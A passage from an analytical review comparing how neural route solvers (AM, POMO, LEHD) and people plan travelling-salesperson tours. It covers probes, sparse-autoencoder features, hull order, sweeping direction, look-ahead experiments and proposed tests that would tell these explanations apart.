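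The linear probes for the point to remove also became more accurate as the solver improved during training. Researchers could track the boundary features during training too. If there were more agreement between these features and the hull than position predicts, and this excess grew as the tours got shorter, that would suggest the features came from learning to build tours.

### Where the features stand on the four levels

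The solver's tours meet the first level, resemblance, but so would almost any tours within about 1 per cent of the shortest. Meeting the second level, readability, would require showing that the boundary features identify hull points in new problems better than position does. Narad and colleagues report no such comparison for boundary or cluster features. Their plots suggest that an SAE can recover whether a point is near the edge or in a particular spot, but this is weak evidence about what the solver has learned, because it receives the coordinates as input.

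Testing for tracking and use, the third and fourth levels, requires changing the input and the features, and the study changed neither. Narad and colleagues call the study "deliberately exploratory" and its evidence mainly correlational, and Askari and colleagues also describe it as correlational. They say their examples don't show that a feature causes any choice of point or improves any tour. One next step they propose is to test whether features predict the solver's choices after controlling for coordinates.

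They also warn that an SAE can introduce artefacts, or "simply mirror distributional properties of the training data". Here the main such property is the square itself. They report the same types of feature across several training runs, but have yet to measure how consistent these features are or compare the SAE with other ways of breaking down the embeddings, which they leave to future work.

### How to separate a hull from a square

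Researchers have already separated two such features in a language model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model could track how many characters the line already has or how many remain. At a single width, either number determines the other, so the researchers rewrapped the same texts to widths from 15 to 150 characters. They found separate families of features for the two quantities. They compare the first to place cells and the second to boundary cells, which are active when an animal is at a certain distance from a wall.

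The route solver's problems all use the same square, so hull points tend to lie near its edges, and a boundary feature could reflect either the hull or position in the square. The easiest way to separate the two needs no new problems, because the ten million existing embeddings include about 1,000 points in each small square of side 0.01. Among points at almost the same position near a corner, many are on the hull and many are not. If a boundary feature has clearly higher values for those on the hull, it must reflect something besides position. It could still reflect the number of neighbours, since a hull point has none on its outer side, so a difference would call for a more controlled test.

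One test is to delete a hull point and check whether the feature becomes active at a point that joins the hull as a result. Rényi and Sulanke's formula implies that deleting a hull point exposes about 0.8 new ones on average, so the experimenter would need to select cases where one appears. Any deletion also alters the other embeddings slightly and leaves the solver with 99 points. To control for this, the experimenter could compare the result with deleting an interior point equally far from the new hull point, or could move the original hull point inside instead of deleting it.

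The opposite change is to halve a layout's size around the centre of the square. This moves every point but keeps the same points on the hull and the same shortest tour, and it puts every point at least 0.25 from the edge of the square. A feature for the edge of the square should then stop activating. A hull feature should stay active, but so should one that measures how far left, right, up or down a point is relative to the rest of the layout.

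A ring of points would distinguish a hull feature from a feature for the extremes of the layout. If 100 points lie on a circle of radius 0.3 centred in the square, all of them are hull points and none is within 0.2 of the square's edge. A hull feature should be active around the whole circle, while a feature for the extremes should be active only near the top, bottom, left and right. A smaller ring inside would provide interior points for comparison.

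Rotating the square of points by 90 degrees is a good test for the spot and separator features. It keeps every cluster and every relation between points, but moves nearly all the points to other parts of the square. A cluster feature should stay active at the same points, while a spot feature should become active at whichever points are now in its spot. To test whether a cluster concept has been split by region, the experimenter could keep one point still and move its neighbours closer. If the feature's value rises, it depends on density as well as position.

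Rotated layouts are exactly as likely in training as the originals, but rings and shrunken layouts are very unlike anything the solver learned from. Askari and colleagues found that AM and POMO do much worse on clustered layouts when trained on evenly scattered points. If a boundary feature failed on a ring, the cause might therefore be that the solver itself fails there. Training a new solver on rings wouldn't help, because it could learn different features. POMO did build its tours differently after retraining on clustered layouts. The web page shows that Narad and colleagues trained solvers on rings and clusters, but they evaluated each solver only on its own kind of layout. The test requires running the original solver and its SAE, unchanged, on the new layouts.

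If a feature passed these tests, an experimenter would still need to check whether the solver uses it. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's internal estimate of the characters so far with the average estimate for a different count, and this changed whether the model predicted a line break. The equivalent test for the route solver is to copy a hull point's boundary value into an interior point. If the SAE has split the boundary among several features, the experimenter would have to change them together.

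## Sweeping round the points in layers

Askari and colleagues studied the behaviour of AM and POMO by measuring the order in which each network visits the points. They found that POMO goes round a layout clockwise and AM anticlockwise, and that both keep moving between the edge and the middle. This sounds much like the hull model of human tour planning, which also follows the boundary and picks up interior points on the way, but whether the two behaviours are really alike depends on what the measurements can detect.

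### Measuring depth and direction

The depth measure uses onion layers. Hull points have depth 0. Remove them, and the points on the hull of what is left have depth 1, and so on inwards. Askari and colleagues divide each depth by the greatest depth in the layout:

$$\rho_t = \frac{d(\pi_t)}{\max(1, \max_v d(v))},$$

where π<sub>t</sub> is the point visited at step t and d is its depth. They cut this scale into B equal bands, with band 1 outermost, so that the point at step t falls in band

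$$b_t = 1 + \min(B-1, \lfloor B\rho_t \rfloor).$$

An oscillation is a trip that leaves band 1, reaches the deeper half of the bands and returns to band 1. In the five-point example, the shortest tour (A, B, C, E, D) makes one oscillation, from C in to E and back out to D.

The direction measure is a signed angle at the starting point. Let **a** be the arrow from the start to the second point of the tour, and **v**<sub>t</sub> the arrow from the start to the point at step t. The angle between them is

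$$\theta_t = \operatorname{atan2}(a^x v_t^y - a^y v_t^x,\ \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v}_t),$$

which is positive anticlockwise and negative clockwise. Askari and colleagues let it run on past 180° and average it over many layouts at each step. In the example, the angles at B, C, E and D are 0°, 37°, 53° and 90°. The same tour drawn backwards gives 0°, −37°, −53° and −90°.

POMO's average angle falls as the tour proceeds and AM's rises, while the other solvers show no consistent direction. AM and POMO also make more deep oscillations than LEHD or L2C-Insert, which inserts points into a partial tour, and the difference grows with the number of points.

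### What the angle shows

When a tour without crossings reaches its last point, the angle equals the interior angle at its starting point, positive if the tour runs anticlockwise and negative if it runs clockwise. The interior angles of a polygon with n sides add up to 180(n − 2) degrees, so with 100 points the average is about 176°.

On evenly scattered layouts of 100 points, all four solvers average at most 0.2 crossings per tour, so nearly all their tours make a turn like this, including LEHD's. But if a solver goes clockwise on half the layouts and anticlockwise on the other half, its average angle stays near zero. The measure therefore shows that AM and POMO each keep to one direction, but not that their individual tours are more like sweeps than LEHD's.

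The direction seems arbitrary, since a tour is the same length both ways. AM and POMO turn in opposite directions despite having almost the same architecture. On a related problem, in which vehicles of limited capacity make several trips from a depot, AM even tends slightly clockwise.

Askari and colleagues link the rigid strategy to the light decoder, which works from embeddings that never change during the tour. They may be right, but LEHD also learned from solved tours shown in both directions, which would discourage a preference for either direction.

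It is also unclear whether POMO tracks the angle from its start at all. Partway through a tour, the experimenters replaced the start's embedding with that of a visited point in another direction. A network that used the angle from its start should then have changed its route. But on a scale where 1 means identical, the old and new orders of the remaining points scored at least 0.96 on average, even when the replacement lay in nearly the opposite direction.

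AM was more sensitive. Between steps 20 and 45, the overlap was 0.63 for replacements in nearly the same direction and 0.38 for replacements in nearly the opposite direction. AM normally chooses its own start. When the experimenters imposed the start instead, replacing the start's embedding had much less effect on AM's next choice.

Rotating a layout changes neither its onion layers nor the angles between its points, so a method that used only these would draw the same tour at any orientation. The solvers' results vary with orientation, which raises further doubt that they work this way. Askari and colleagues tried six orientations of each layout and recorded the difference between the best and worst gap. This difference averaged 1.0 percentage point for LEHD, 1.7 for POMO and 4.8 for AM on evenly scattered 100-point layouts, and 2.4, 11.6 and 80.0 on clustered ones.

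AM and POMO must therefore also use where the points lie on the page, as the position features in the previous section suggest. Some orientations may have put points outside the square the networks trained on, which could explain part of the difference.

### Hull order without short tours

The study also tested the solvers on seven kinds of 500-point layout. "Explosion" usually means that the scattered points have a hole among them, "expansion" that they have an empty strip, and "implosion" that some are drawn together in one area. A grid layout has a patch of regular rows, and a mixed layout combines clusters with scattered points. Each cell below gives the average gap, then the share of tours that broke hull order, both in per cent. All the networks were trained on layouts of 100 evenly scattered points, except the POMO version retrained on clusters.

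| Layout | AM | POMO | POMO, retrained on clusters | LEHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 21.0 / 1.0 | 34.0 / 16.3 | 24.6 / 3 | 1.6 / 15.3 |
| Grid | 21.1 / 0.1 | 26.9 / 8.9 | 22.2 / 3 | 1.8 / 19.2 |
| Explosion | 18.8 / 0.5 | 33.1 / 3.2 | 24.9 / 2 | 2.1 / 5.5 |
| Expansion | 18.3 / 0.0 | 34.7 / 1.7 | 24.1 / 0 | 2.7 / 3.5 |
| Implosion | 34.1 / 1.4 | 33.0 / 16.5 | 24.2 / 5 | 3.8 / 35.6 |
| Mixed | 21.3 / 1.0 | 35.7 / 34.0 | 25.2 / 8 | 2.3 / 19.5 |
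| Clustered | 51.8 / 25.0 | 43.5 / 59.5 | 24.7 / 3 | 5.4 / 48.0 |

Keeping hull order doesn't make a tour short. On uniform layouts, AM keeps hull order in 99 per cent of its tours, but they are 21 per cent too long. LEHD breaks hull order in 15 per cent of its tours, yet its tours are only 1.6 per cent too long. A uniform 500-point layout has about 16 hull points, and a single mistake near the edge can break their order while adding almost nothing to the tour's length.

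In *Convex hull and tour crossings in the Euclidean traveling salesperson problem*, van Rooij, Stege and Schactman argued that people's hull order might be a by-product of avoiding crossings. That can't explain POMO's hull order, because its tours of uniform 500-point layouts average 50 crossings, compared with about five for AM, yet 84 per cent of POMO's tours keep hull order. A general drift round the layout would be enough to keep the outer points in order. As with people, though, we lack a fair baseline, such as how often the nearest-neighbour rule keeps hull order on the same layouts.

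The table also shows that POMO does not follow a strict sweep. Hull points appear in hull order when viewed from anywhere inside or on the hull, so a solver that visited every point in order of angle would never break hull order. POMO breaks it in most clustered layouts, so it only tends to sweep, and clusters disrupt that tendency.

### Retraining on clusters

Askari and colleagues also retrained POMO on clustered layouts, then divided each cluster into its own onion layers and counted the oscillations between them. The retrained network oscillated more within clusters than the original POMO or the other solvers. The researchers conclude that it now oscillates within one cluster before moving to the next. Because the consistent direction persisted in retrained versions of both AM and POMO, they suggest that the networks apply the same strategy inside each cluster, as if it were a separate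 problem.

This resembles the divide-and-conquer strategy that Park, Harsch and colleagues suggest for people. But counting oscillations inside clusters doesn't show that the tour finishes one cluster before starting another. The deviance score that Marupudi and colleagues used for people would test this directly, since it counts how often a tour passes between clusters. A consistent direction over the whole tour also doesn't establish a sweep within each cluster. To test for one, the experimenters would have to measure the angle anew from the point where the tour enters each cluster.

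Retraining reduced POMO's gap on all seven kinds of layout at 500 points. At 100 points, the size it trained on, the gap fell from 7.0 to 2.6 per cent on clustered layouts but rose from 0.9 to 3.2 per cent on uniform ones.

### Following the hull or sweeping by angle

The human hull model travels in a set direction from a given start. MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle say this is how it differs from standard hull methods (*Modelling human performance on the travelling salesperson problem*, 1999). At this level of description, the model does much the same as POMO, except that it chooses its direction at random.

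People and neural solvers seem to differ in how readily their tours turn inwards. In MacGregor's 2012 experiment, people's tours had 2.41 indentations on average, 0.13 fewer than the shortest tours for the same points. Askari and colleagues found that AM and POMO make more deep trips inwards than LEHD, whose tours are close to the shortest. If the two counts measure the same thing, people turn inwards less often than the best tours require, while AM and POMO do so more often. But MacGregor counted every indentation, on layouts of only 10 points, while Askari and colleagues counted only deep trips, on larger layouts. A fair comparison would need to use the same measure for people and networks.

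Hull order can't distinguish between the two descriptions, because both predict it. It also doesn't determine most of a tour. *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space* found that people's tours differed significantly in length from random tours that follow the hull and don't cross themselves, on 20 of 21 layouts. A better test would use layouts with equally short tours that pass through the layers differently. Tak and colleagues recommend this kind of test, in which a model makes a "risky" prediction.

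Two rings of dots would work. Put an even number m of dots at equal intervals round a circle of radius R, and m more round a smaller circle of radius r, so that each inner dot lies directly between an outer dot and the centre. A two-lap tour goes round the outer ring, steps in and comes back round the inner ring. A zigzag tour goes round only once, visiting each inner dot and its outer partner together. The two tours are equally long when

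$$R - r = (R + r)\sin(\pi/m),$$

which means that the gap between the rings equals the average of the spacings along them.

With 12 dots per ring and an outer radius of 10 cm, the inner radius is 5.9 cm and both tours are 98.7 cm long. No tour is shorter. A line between two outer dots is at least one outer spacing long, a line between two inner dots is at least one inner spacing long, and a line between the rings is at least as long as the average of the two spacings. Two lines meet at each dot, so any tour is at least 12 outer spacings plus 12 inner spacings long, which is the length of both tours.

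Neither tour crosses itself and both keep hull order, but the two-lap tour has one indentation and the zigzag has six. The zigzag goes round the centre in one direction throughout, while the two-lap tour reverses halfway. Someone who starts with the outline and bends it inwards only where necessary should choose the two-lap tour, while a solver that sweeps round the centre, moving in and out as it goes, should choose the zigzag.

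There are twelve two-lap tours and only two zigzags, so a single choice would mean little. A better test would vary the inner radius and find where the choice switches. With no bias, it should switch at 5.9 cm, the radius above which the zigzag is shorter than the two-lap tour. If people prefer few indentations, they should keep choosing two laps at somewhat larger radii. For a network trained on 100 points, the same test needs 50 dots per ring and an inner radius of 8.8 cm. Rings are very different from the training layouts, so an outright failure would tell us little about which strategy the network normally uses.

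### Where people start and which way they go

POMO and LEHD begin at an arbitrary point, but AM chooses its start, as people do. In MacGregor's 2012 experiment, people began on the boundary in 71 per cent of tours, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Another 18 per cent of tours began at the most central point. One person began on the boundary in only one of 15 problems, while others always did.

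In MacGregor's 2014 paper, people started at a point on the boundary in 56 per cent of 285 tours. Most of the tours were through layouts with a large cluster, and MacGregor suggests that the clusters may have drawn people away from the boundary. But only 28 per cent of the points in these layouts were on the boundary, so people still started there twice as often as chance would predict.

MacGregor considered whether people prefer to start on the boundary because they start on a mental outline, because boundary points stand out, or because starting there gives better results. He found no persuasive evidence for any of these explanations. In the experiment where he told people where to begin, the average gaps were almost equal (4.2 per cent from the boundary and 3.8 per cent from the centre). There was only weak evidence that starting from the centre led to more crossings, which appeared in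 seven of 100 tours from the centre and two of 100 from the boundary.

The preference can be stronger for open paths, where the start does affect the length. In *Planning Your Route*, 30 students chose only the starting point, and a program found the best path from there. The 22 who did well chose a hull point 96 per cent of the time and the point farthest from the centre 42 per cent. Their choices may reflect good planning rather than habit. One could compare AM with people by counting how often it starts on the hull.

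Much less is known about direction, since these studies report where people began but not which way they went round. *Neuropsychological Evidence Underlying Counterclockwise Bias in Running* notes that most people prefer to run anticlockwise on a track, and IFLScience's *Humans have a strong tendency to walk counterclockwise* reports the same preference among walkers in 32 of 33 trials. But running and walking are poor evidence for which way people go when they join dots with a mouse.

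The layout of the points may matter more than a preferred direction. In *Performance of Young Children on "Traveling Salesperson" Navigation Tasks*, adults with two goals to visit always went to the nearer one first. Experimenters who recorded the order of people's clicks could check for a preferred direction in their existing data.

### Do people adapt where the networks don't?

People seem to respond to patterns in the layout. In *Cognitive Decision-Making in TSP Tasks* (2025), Chen and Lyu made dot patterns out of line drawings, then weakened the lines by deleting or moving dots. They asked 130 students to mark the lines they saw, which showed how much people agreed about them. Another 17 people drew tours. Chen and Lyu conclude that people plan along visible lines and that this makes them more efficient.

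The evidence that people follow the lines is stronger than the evidence that doing so helps them. Tours of the original patterns had more crossings than tours of patterns with the same number of dots in shifted positions, as we would expect if people followed lines that cross. In Chen and Lyu's statistical model, clearer lines were associated with more crossings and, through those crossings, with longer tours. The direct comparison of tour lengths favoured the original patterns, but the difference was tiny.

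People draw better tours when the dots are clustered, but AM and POMO do worse. At 100 points, AM's gap rises from 4.4 per cent on uniform layouts to 41.4 per cent on clustered ones, and POMO's rises from 0.9 to 7.0 per cent. After training on clusters, however, POMO does slightly better on clustered layouts than on uniform ones (2.6 against 3.2 per cent), as people do. The original networks' trouble with clusters therefore comes at least partly from their training, and people have seen both clustered and scattered things all their lives.

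A fairer test of flexibility would train one network on both clustered and unclustered layouts. If the network made its in-and-out moves within clusters on clustered layouts and across the whole layout on unclustered ones, it would be changing its strategy to suit the layout without retraining.

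## Distance, near neighbours and looking ahead

Outlines, clusters and sweeps describe a whole layout, but building a tour also means repeatedly choosing the next point. The simplest guide to that choice is distance. The nearest-neighbour rule uses only distance, which is why its tours end with long steps. Avoiding these steps requires some form of look-ahead, meaning that information about later steps affects the choice of the next one.

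### What a probe for distance picks up

Zhang and colleagues ran AM, POMO and LEHD on 10,000 random problems. For each problem, they took the current point and a random unvisited point, joined their embeddings into one list of 256 numbers, and trained a linear probe to predict the distance between the points. A second version of the probe also received the two embeddings multiplied together number by number. R² is the share of the variation in distance that a probe accounts for. The last two columns of the table are for a different task, described below. All the figures are for 20-point problems.

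| Embeddings | Distance (R²), linear | Distance (R²), with products | Optimal or greedy link (AUC), linear | Optimal or greedy link (AUC), with products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM, before any attention | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| AM, last encoder layer | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| POMO, last encoder layer | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| LEHD, last decoder layer | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

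The 0.71 from AM's first embeddings is the work of the probe, and we can calculate it without a network. If u and v are a point's coordinates measured from the centre of the square, the squared distance between points i and j is

$$D^2 = (u_i^2 + v_i^2) + (u_j^2 + v_j^2) - 2(u_iu_j + v_iv_j).$$

For evenly scattered points, the products in the last bracket account for exactly 5/7 (about 71 per cent) of the variation in D², and about the same share of the variation in D. The probe therefore does as well on AM's first embeddings as it would on the raw coordinates.

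The formula also shows that a high R² doesn't mean the probe can identify which points are near. If the current point is at the centre of the square, u<sub>i</sub> and v<sub>i</sub> are zero, so the products vanish and the probe predicts the same distance to every other point. To rank the points by nearness, it also needs the squares, u<sub>j</sub>² + v<sub>j</sub>². One encoder layer seems to be enough to supply them, since on 100-point problems the probe with products reaches 0.99 after the first layer of both AM and POMO. The decoder also scores each point by multiplying its key with a query, so AM and POMO have what they need to find near neighbours after the first encoder layer.

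The 0.25 and 0.20 in the first column are much weaker evidence than they look, because without products a linear probe can only add one number for the current point to another for the unvisited point. The most useful number is how central each point is, since a point in a corner is farther from most others than a point in the middle. For evenly scattered points, this accounts for about 23 per cent of the variation in distance. On 100-point problems AM scored 0.22 and POMO 0.20. On 20-point problems a probe can do slightly better, because the embeddings can also reflect how spread out the points in each problem are. Zhang and colleagues conclude that all three networks have learned to represent distance linearly, but for AM and POMO the linear figures show at most that the embeddings encode how central a point is.

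LEHD's 0.94 is different because its decoder receives the current point as an input, and attention can write the distance from that point into the embedding of every unvisited one. The linear probe scored 0.999 after the first decoder layer, but only 0.26 when Zhang and colleagues used embeddings from before the decoder's attention. The score for the distance between two unvisited points was only 0.09 at the last layer. LEHD therefore represents how far each unvisited point is from the current one, but has little linear information about how far the unvisited points are from one another.

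### Optimal links and merely short ones

The second task was to tell a link in the shortest tour from the link the nearest-neighbour rule would choose. For each problem, Zhang and colleagues computed the shortest tour and the best nearest-neighbour tour, and found a point where the two diverged. In the five-point example, the nearest-neighbour rule goes from A to E but the shortest tour goes from A to B, so the pair A, B would be a positive example and A, E a negative one. To make sure no equally short tour made a label wrong, they solved each problem twice more, once with the positive link forbidden and once with the negative link required, and checked that the tour got longer both times.

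The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes on the last encoder layers of AM and POMO scored 0.76, and a probe on LEHD's last decoder layer scored 0.86. A classifier that used only the link's length scored 0.64. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the networks have learned to avoid short-sighted choices.

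But the task is flawed, because every negative example leads to the nearest unvisited point and no positive example does. A feature that marked the nearest point would separate the two kinds perfectly, even in a network that represented nothing about shortest tours. The 0.64 doesn't rule this out, because length alone doesn't determine which point is nearest, and a link that is short in one layout may be long in another. Deeper layers do better, with POMO's linear score on 100-point problems rising from 0.62 after one layer to 0.79 after six, but those layers could be computing which point is nearest. A better test would include optimal links that lead to the nearest point, and links that are neither optimal nor lead to the nearest point.

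To locate this information within an embedding, Zhang and colleagues looked for coefficients in the fitted probes that were both large and statistically significant, a method they call coefficient significance probing. For LEHD, two of the 128 numbers in the unvisited point's embedding, the 31st and the 97th, had the largest coefficients for optimal links. The same two had the largest coefficients when they gave 100-point problems to a network trained on 20-point problems. In AM and POMO, the important numbers mostly changed between the two sizes.

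They then intervened on the 128 numbers in LEHD's last layer. With all of them, LEHD's gap at 100 points was 0.57 per cent. With only the 31st and 97th, it was 0.65 per cent, and at 1,000 points the gap rose only from 3.17 to 3.56 per cent. Setting these two to zero and keeping the other 126 raised the gap at 100 points to 60 per cent. Setting only one of them to zero did little harm, so each can largely replace the other.

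This shows which numbers LEHD uses, but not which concept they represent. LEHD's output step turns each final embedding into a single score with a weighted sum, so some numbers in the last layer must determine the score. The coefficients hint that the probe for optimal links partly detects points that are not the nearest. On 20-point problems, a higher value of the 31st number predicts both a longer distance and an optimal link, while a higher value of the 97th predicts a shorter distance and a greedy link.

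### What LEHD encodes about its later choices

Askari and colleagues avoided the problem with optimal links by probing for the solver's own later choices instead. They let a solver build its greedy tour and recorded the order. At each step, a linear probe scored every unvisited point from that point's embedding, and they checked whether the highest-scoring point was the one the solver would visit one, two or more steps later. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each number of steps ahead. The table shows the probe's accuracy (%) at the fifth of LEHD's six decoder layers on 100-point problems.

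| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 95.6 | 86.0 | 58.1 | 32.9 | 22.4 | 16.7 |
| Only where LEHD's next choice is not the nearest point | 83.4 | 68.4 | 39.4 | 30.1 | 19.7 | 15.2 |

In the last layer, the probe's accuracy two steps ahead is 82 per cent. With dozens of unvisited points to choose from, even 20 per cent is far better than guessing, but Askari and colleagues put the useful limit at four or five steps. For AM and POMO, they used products of the decoder's state and each point's embedding or key as the probe's input. The probe was almost perfect one step ahead, as expected, because the decoder chooses the next point using the same quantities. Its accuracy fell sharply for later steps, especially on larger problems.

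LEHD's attention shows a similar pattern. In the later decoder layers, the current point gives most weight to the points that LEHD will visit over the next few steps. Askari and colleagues compare this with model predictive control, an engineering method that plans several moves, carries out only the first and plans again.

The second row of the table is a control for the nearest-neighbour rule. If LEHD always went to the nearest point, a probe could predict much of the route from distances alone. Accuracy drops when the experimenters leave out the steps where LEHD does go to the nearest point, but it remains well above chance. However, this control doesn't rule out simpler explanations of the probe's accuracy at later steps. When a solver passes over the nearest point, it may well visit that point immediately afterwards, and a probe that chose the nearest point would then be right about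 step two. LEHD's second choice for the next step may also often be the point it visits after that. To measure how much these explanations matter, the experimenters could train a baseline probe on only each point's distance and direction from the current point, and count how often LEHD's second choice at one step becomes its first choice at the next.

### Moving the later points

Askari and colleagues also altered LEHD's embeddings to test whether it uses what it encodes about later steps. At a given step, they identified LEHD's first and second choices for the next point. They made it take the second choice and continue, to get an alternative route. Then they returned to the original step and pushed the embeddings of the second to fifth points on that route along the directions the probes had found. They left the embeddings of the first and second choices unchanged.

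Pushing the embeddings along the probes' directions shifted LEHD's preference towards its second choice. Pushes of the same size in random directions did not have this effect, nor did pushes on points much later in the route. The main experiment used pushes about a quarter as large as the embeddings, which left the direction of each embedding almost unchanged (a cosine similarity of 0.97). The altered embeddings were therefore not wildly unusual, though a small change can still activate a normally inactive pathway. The probes' directions may also partly encode nearness to the current point. If so, the pushes would have made the alternative route look closer as well as more likely.

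A second experiment changed the layout instead of the embeddings. It used only steps where LEHD gave its second choice a probability above 20 per cent, because usually one point gets nearly all the probability. The experimenters moved each of the second to fifth points of the alternative route towards the point before it. This shortened the route, and LEHD's preference again shifted towards it, more strongly late in the tour than early on. POMO's preference shifted the same way, but much less.

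Moving the same points farther apart had no meaningful effect, which is harder to explain, because it lengthens the alternative route and should make it less attractive to a solver that compares routes. Moving the points together also creates a tight group beside LEHD's second choice, so a solver that simply favoured points with close neighbours would respond to the change without working out any sequence. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by shortening the alternative route without making it more crowded, for example by straightening a zigzag.

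Even with these doubts, the evidence for look-ahead is stronger than the evidence for boundary or cluster features, because nobody has yet changed those features to see whether the tour changes. Experimenters found look-ahead information, altered it and saw the predicted change in the next choice. They got a similar result by moving the points, and they report similar results for routes in which a vehicle of limited capacity makes several trips from a depot.

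### Where the route has to end

LEHD also uses the position of a more distant point, the starting point, where the tour must finish. Suppose the unvisited points lie in a row, the current point is below the middle of the row, and the starting point is beyond the row's right end. A short route goes to the left end first and then along the row to the right. If the starting point were beyond the left end instead, the route should visit the row in the opposite order.

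Askari and colleagues tested this by replacing the starting point's embedding, as they did for AM and POMO. They measured how far the order of the remaining points changed using the longest common subsequence, the largest set of points that appear in the same order in both routes, as a share of the points compared. For example, the orders 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 3, 4, 5, 2 share the subsequence 1, 3, 4, 5, which gives 0.8. They also compared the new order with the old one reversed. In the table, the angle is between the old and new starting points, as seen from the current point. Each cell gives the agreement with the old order, then with its reverse. The figures for AM cover steps 20 to 45.

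| Angle | LEHD | AM | POMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 0.77 / 0.15 | 0.63 / 0.16 | 0.96 / 0.03 |
| 30–60° | 0.68 / 0.23 | 0.56 / 0.18 | 0.96 / 0.03 |
| 60–90° | 0.61 / 0.30 | 0.46 / 0.22 | 0.97 / 0.04 |
| 90–120° | 0.52 / 0.40 | 0.37 / 0.25 | 0.97 / 0.04 |
| 120–150° | 0.43 / 0.49 | 0.35 / 0.26 | 0.96 / 0.04 |
| 150–180° | 0.39 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.26 | 0.96 / 0.05 |

When the new starting point lies in nearly the opposite direction, LEHD's new order agrees more with the reverse of the old order than with the old order. POMO's order hardly changes, and AM's changes a great deal but doesn't reverse. Two unrelated orders of 60 points would have an agreement score of about 0.2, so AM's agreement with the reversed order is not much better than chance.

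Direction seems to affect LEHD's next choice more than distance does. The choice changed most when the replacement lay in a very different direction, and least when it lay within 15° of the original direction but was at least 30 per cent nearer or farther.

LEHD doesn't need a hidden plan for the whole tour to do this, because it learned to find the shortest path from the current point to the starting point through all the unvisited points. Changing the starting point gives it a different problem, and a reversed route may be a good answer. The experiment shows that LEHD uses its destination sensibly. AM and POMO also receive the starting point at every step, so POMO's lack of response is more surprising.

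### How far ahead people look

People often go to the nearest dot, but their tours have too few crossings for that to be their only rule. They may also look a few dots ahead or start from an outline.

The most direct evidence on look-ahead comes from the time people take between moves. *Planning times during traveling salesman's problem* (Basso, Bisiacchi and colleagues, 2001) reports that healthy people plan a short section of the route before they start, then keep planning at a constant rate as they draw. This suggests a small planning window that moves along the route, much like the pattern in LEHD. But a steady rate would also be consistent with choosing one dot at a time and never looking further ahead.

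Members of the same group later favoured that second reading. *A Computational Model of Human Planning in the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Cutini, Di Ferdinando and colleagues, 2005) describes experiments by Basso and others on routes with a fixed start and end. People used three simple rules: go to the nearest dot, work from left to right, or work from top to bottom. They often switched rules partway through. Patients with frontal-lobe injuries switched less often, as did healthy people during magnetic stimulation of the frontal lobes. Cutini and colleagues conclude that people don't need a complete plan, "only the next move".

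They built a model on this principle. It analyses the orientation of the remaining dots, uses the result to pick one of the three rules, takes one step and repeats. In half of the patterns they tested, its route was the one that people drew most often. The model does not look ahead, so a good match to people is possible without look-ahead on small problems. Cutini, Bisiacchi and Zorzi (2008), in *Visuospatial Planning in the Traveling Salesperson Problem*, likewise explain healthy people's performance by visual rules that these people monitor continuously and change when necessary.

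People's mistakes also suggest that they don't look far ahead. In the 2004 experiment, for example, many of them followed a smooth curve of dots into a crossing. This is compatible with looking two or three dots ahead or not looking ahead at all.

How people plan also depends on what they can see. *Get the unbalance right* describes an experiment by Wiener and colleagues in which people walked the shortest route they could find between certain boxes on the floor. One group saw the target boxes marked, while the other had a list of them. With many targets, the group that saw the marks took shorter routes. Wiener and colleagues suggest that the group with the list had to hold the locations in memory and so planned a piece at a time. They may have begun with the region closest to the start and worked towards the goal, going to the nearest target within each region.

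If so, limited memory is one reason why people plan in short stretches. LEHD receives all the unvisited points again at every step, so memory doesn't explain why the probes' accuracy fades after four or five steps. Later points may rarely affect which next step is best, or LEHD's later choices may be less settled, so that its current state can't predict them. The windows for people and LEHD could therefore be similar in length but have different causes. Regional planning also differs from planning a few steps ahead, because someone who plans by region knows roughly where the route will go much later but hasn't chosen the next few dots.

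### Improving a tour over several attempts

People can also learn from a finished tour. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada let 28 students solve 28 problems as often as they liked. After each attempt, the students learned how much longer their tour was than the shortest one. They produced 6,441 tours and spent 2.6 hours on average. They were an unusually keen group, because Acuña and Parada analysed only entrants to a prize competition who came within 5 per cent of the shortest tour on every problem.

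The students' last tours were significantly shorter than their first. Part of this improvement follows from the rules of the game, which didn't let anyone move on to the next problem until they had a tour within 5 per cent. The more informative result concerns which links they changed. Acuña and Parada compared each new attempt with the student's best tour so far, and defined the quality of the change as

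$$q = p_{\text{kept}} - p_{\text{removed}},$$

where p<sub>kept</sub> is the share of the kept links that belong to every shortest tour and p<sub>removed</sub> is the same share for the removed links. If someone keeps 16 links, 12 of them optimal, and removes four, one of them optimal, then q = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Random changes would give an average of zero.

The average was significantly above zero, so the students tended to keep optimal links and remove others. This ability declined by at most about 4 per cent for every eight attempts at the same problem. Acuña and Parada suggest that people ran out of ideas and began making changes more randomly.

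This is the nearest human counterpart to the probe for optimal links, since both test the ability to tell optimal links from others. Distance could explain part of both results, but in opposite ways. In the probing task, the optimal link is always longer than its rival. In a finished tour, the longest links are likely to include many of the mistakes, so someone who just replaced long links would also score above zero. Comparing kept and removed links of the same length could show whether people use more than length to identify optimal links.

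The result provides little evidence about look-ahead, because a person revising a tour can see all of it. AM, POMO and LEHD do not revise tours in greedy mode, where they build one tour and stop. A fairer comparison would be with solvers such as DRHG that remove and rebuild parts of a finished tour. An experimenter could calculate q for these solvers' changes in the same way.

### How close the parallel is

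Look-ahead in LEHD is the best-supported concept in the networks so far. There is good evidence that a probe can read LEHD's later choices and some evidence that these affect its next one. There is also good evidence that people use distance, but the evidence that they look several dots ahead is indirect and has other explanations. The evidence that people use an outline is stronger and includes their choices between equally short tours. So no concept yet has strong evidence in both networks and people. The evidence for the outline in people is strong, but less so than the evidence for look-ahead in LEHD.

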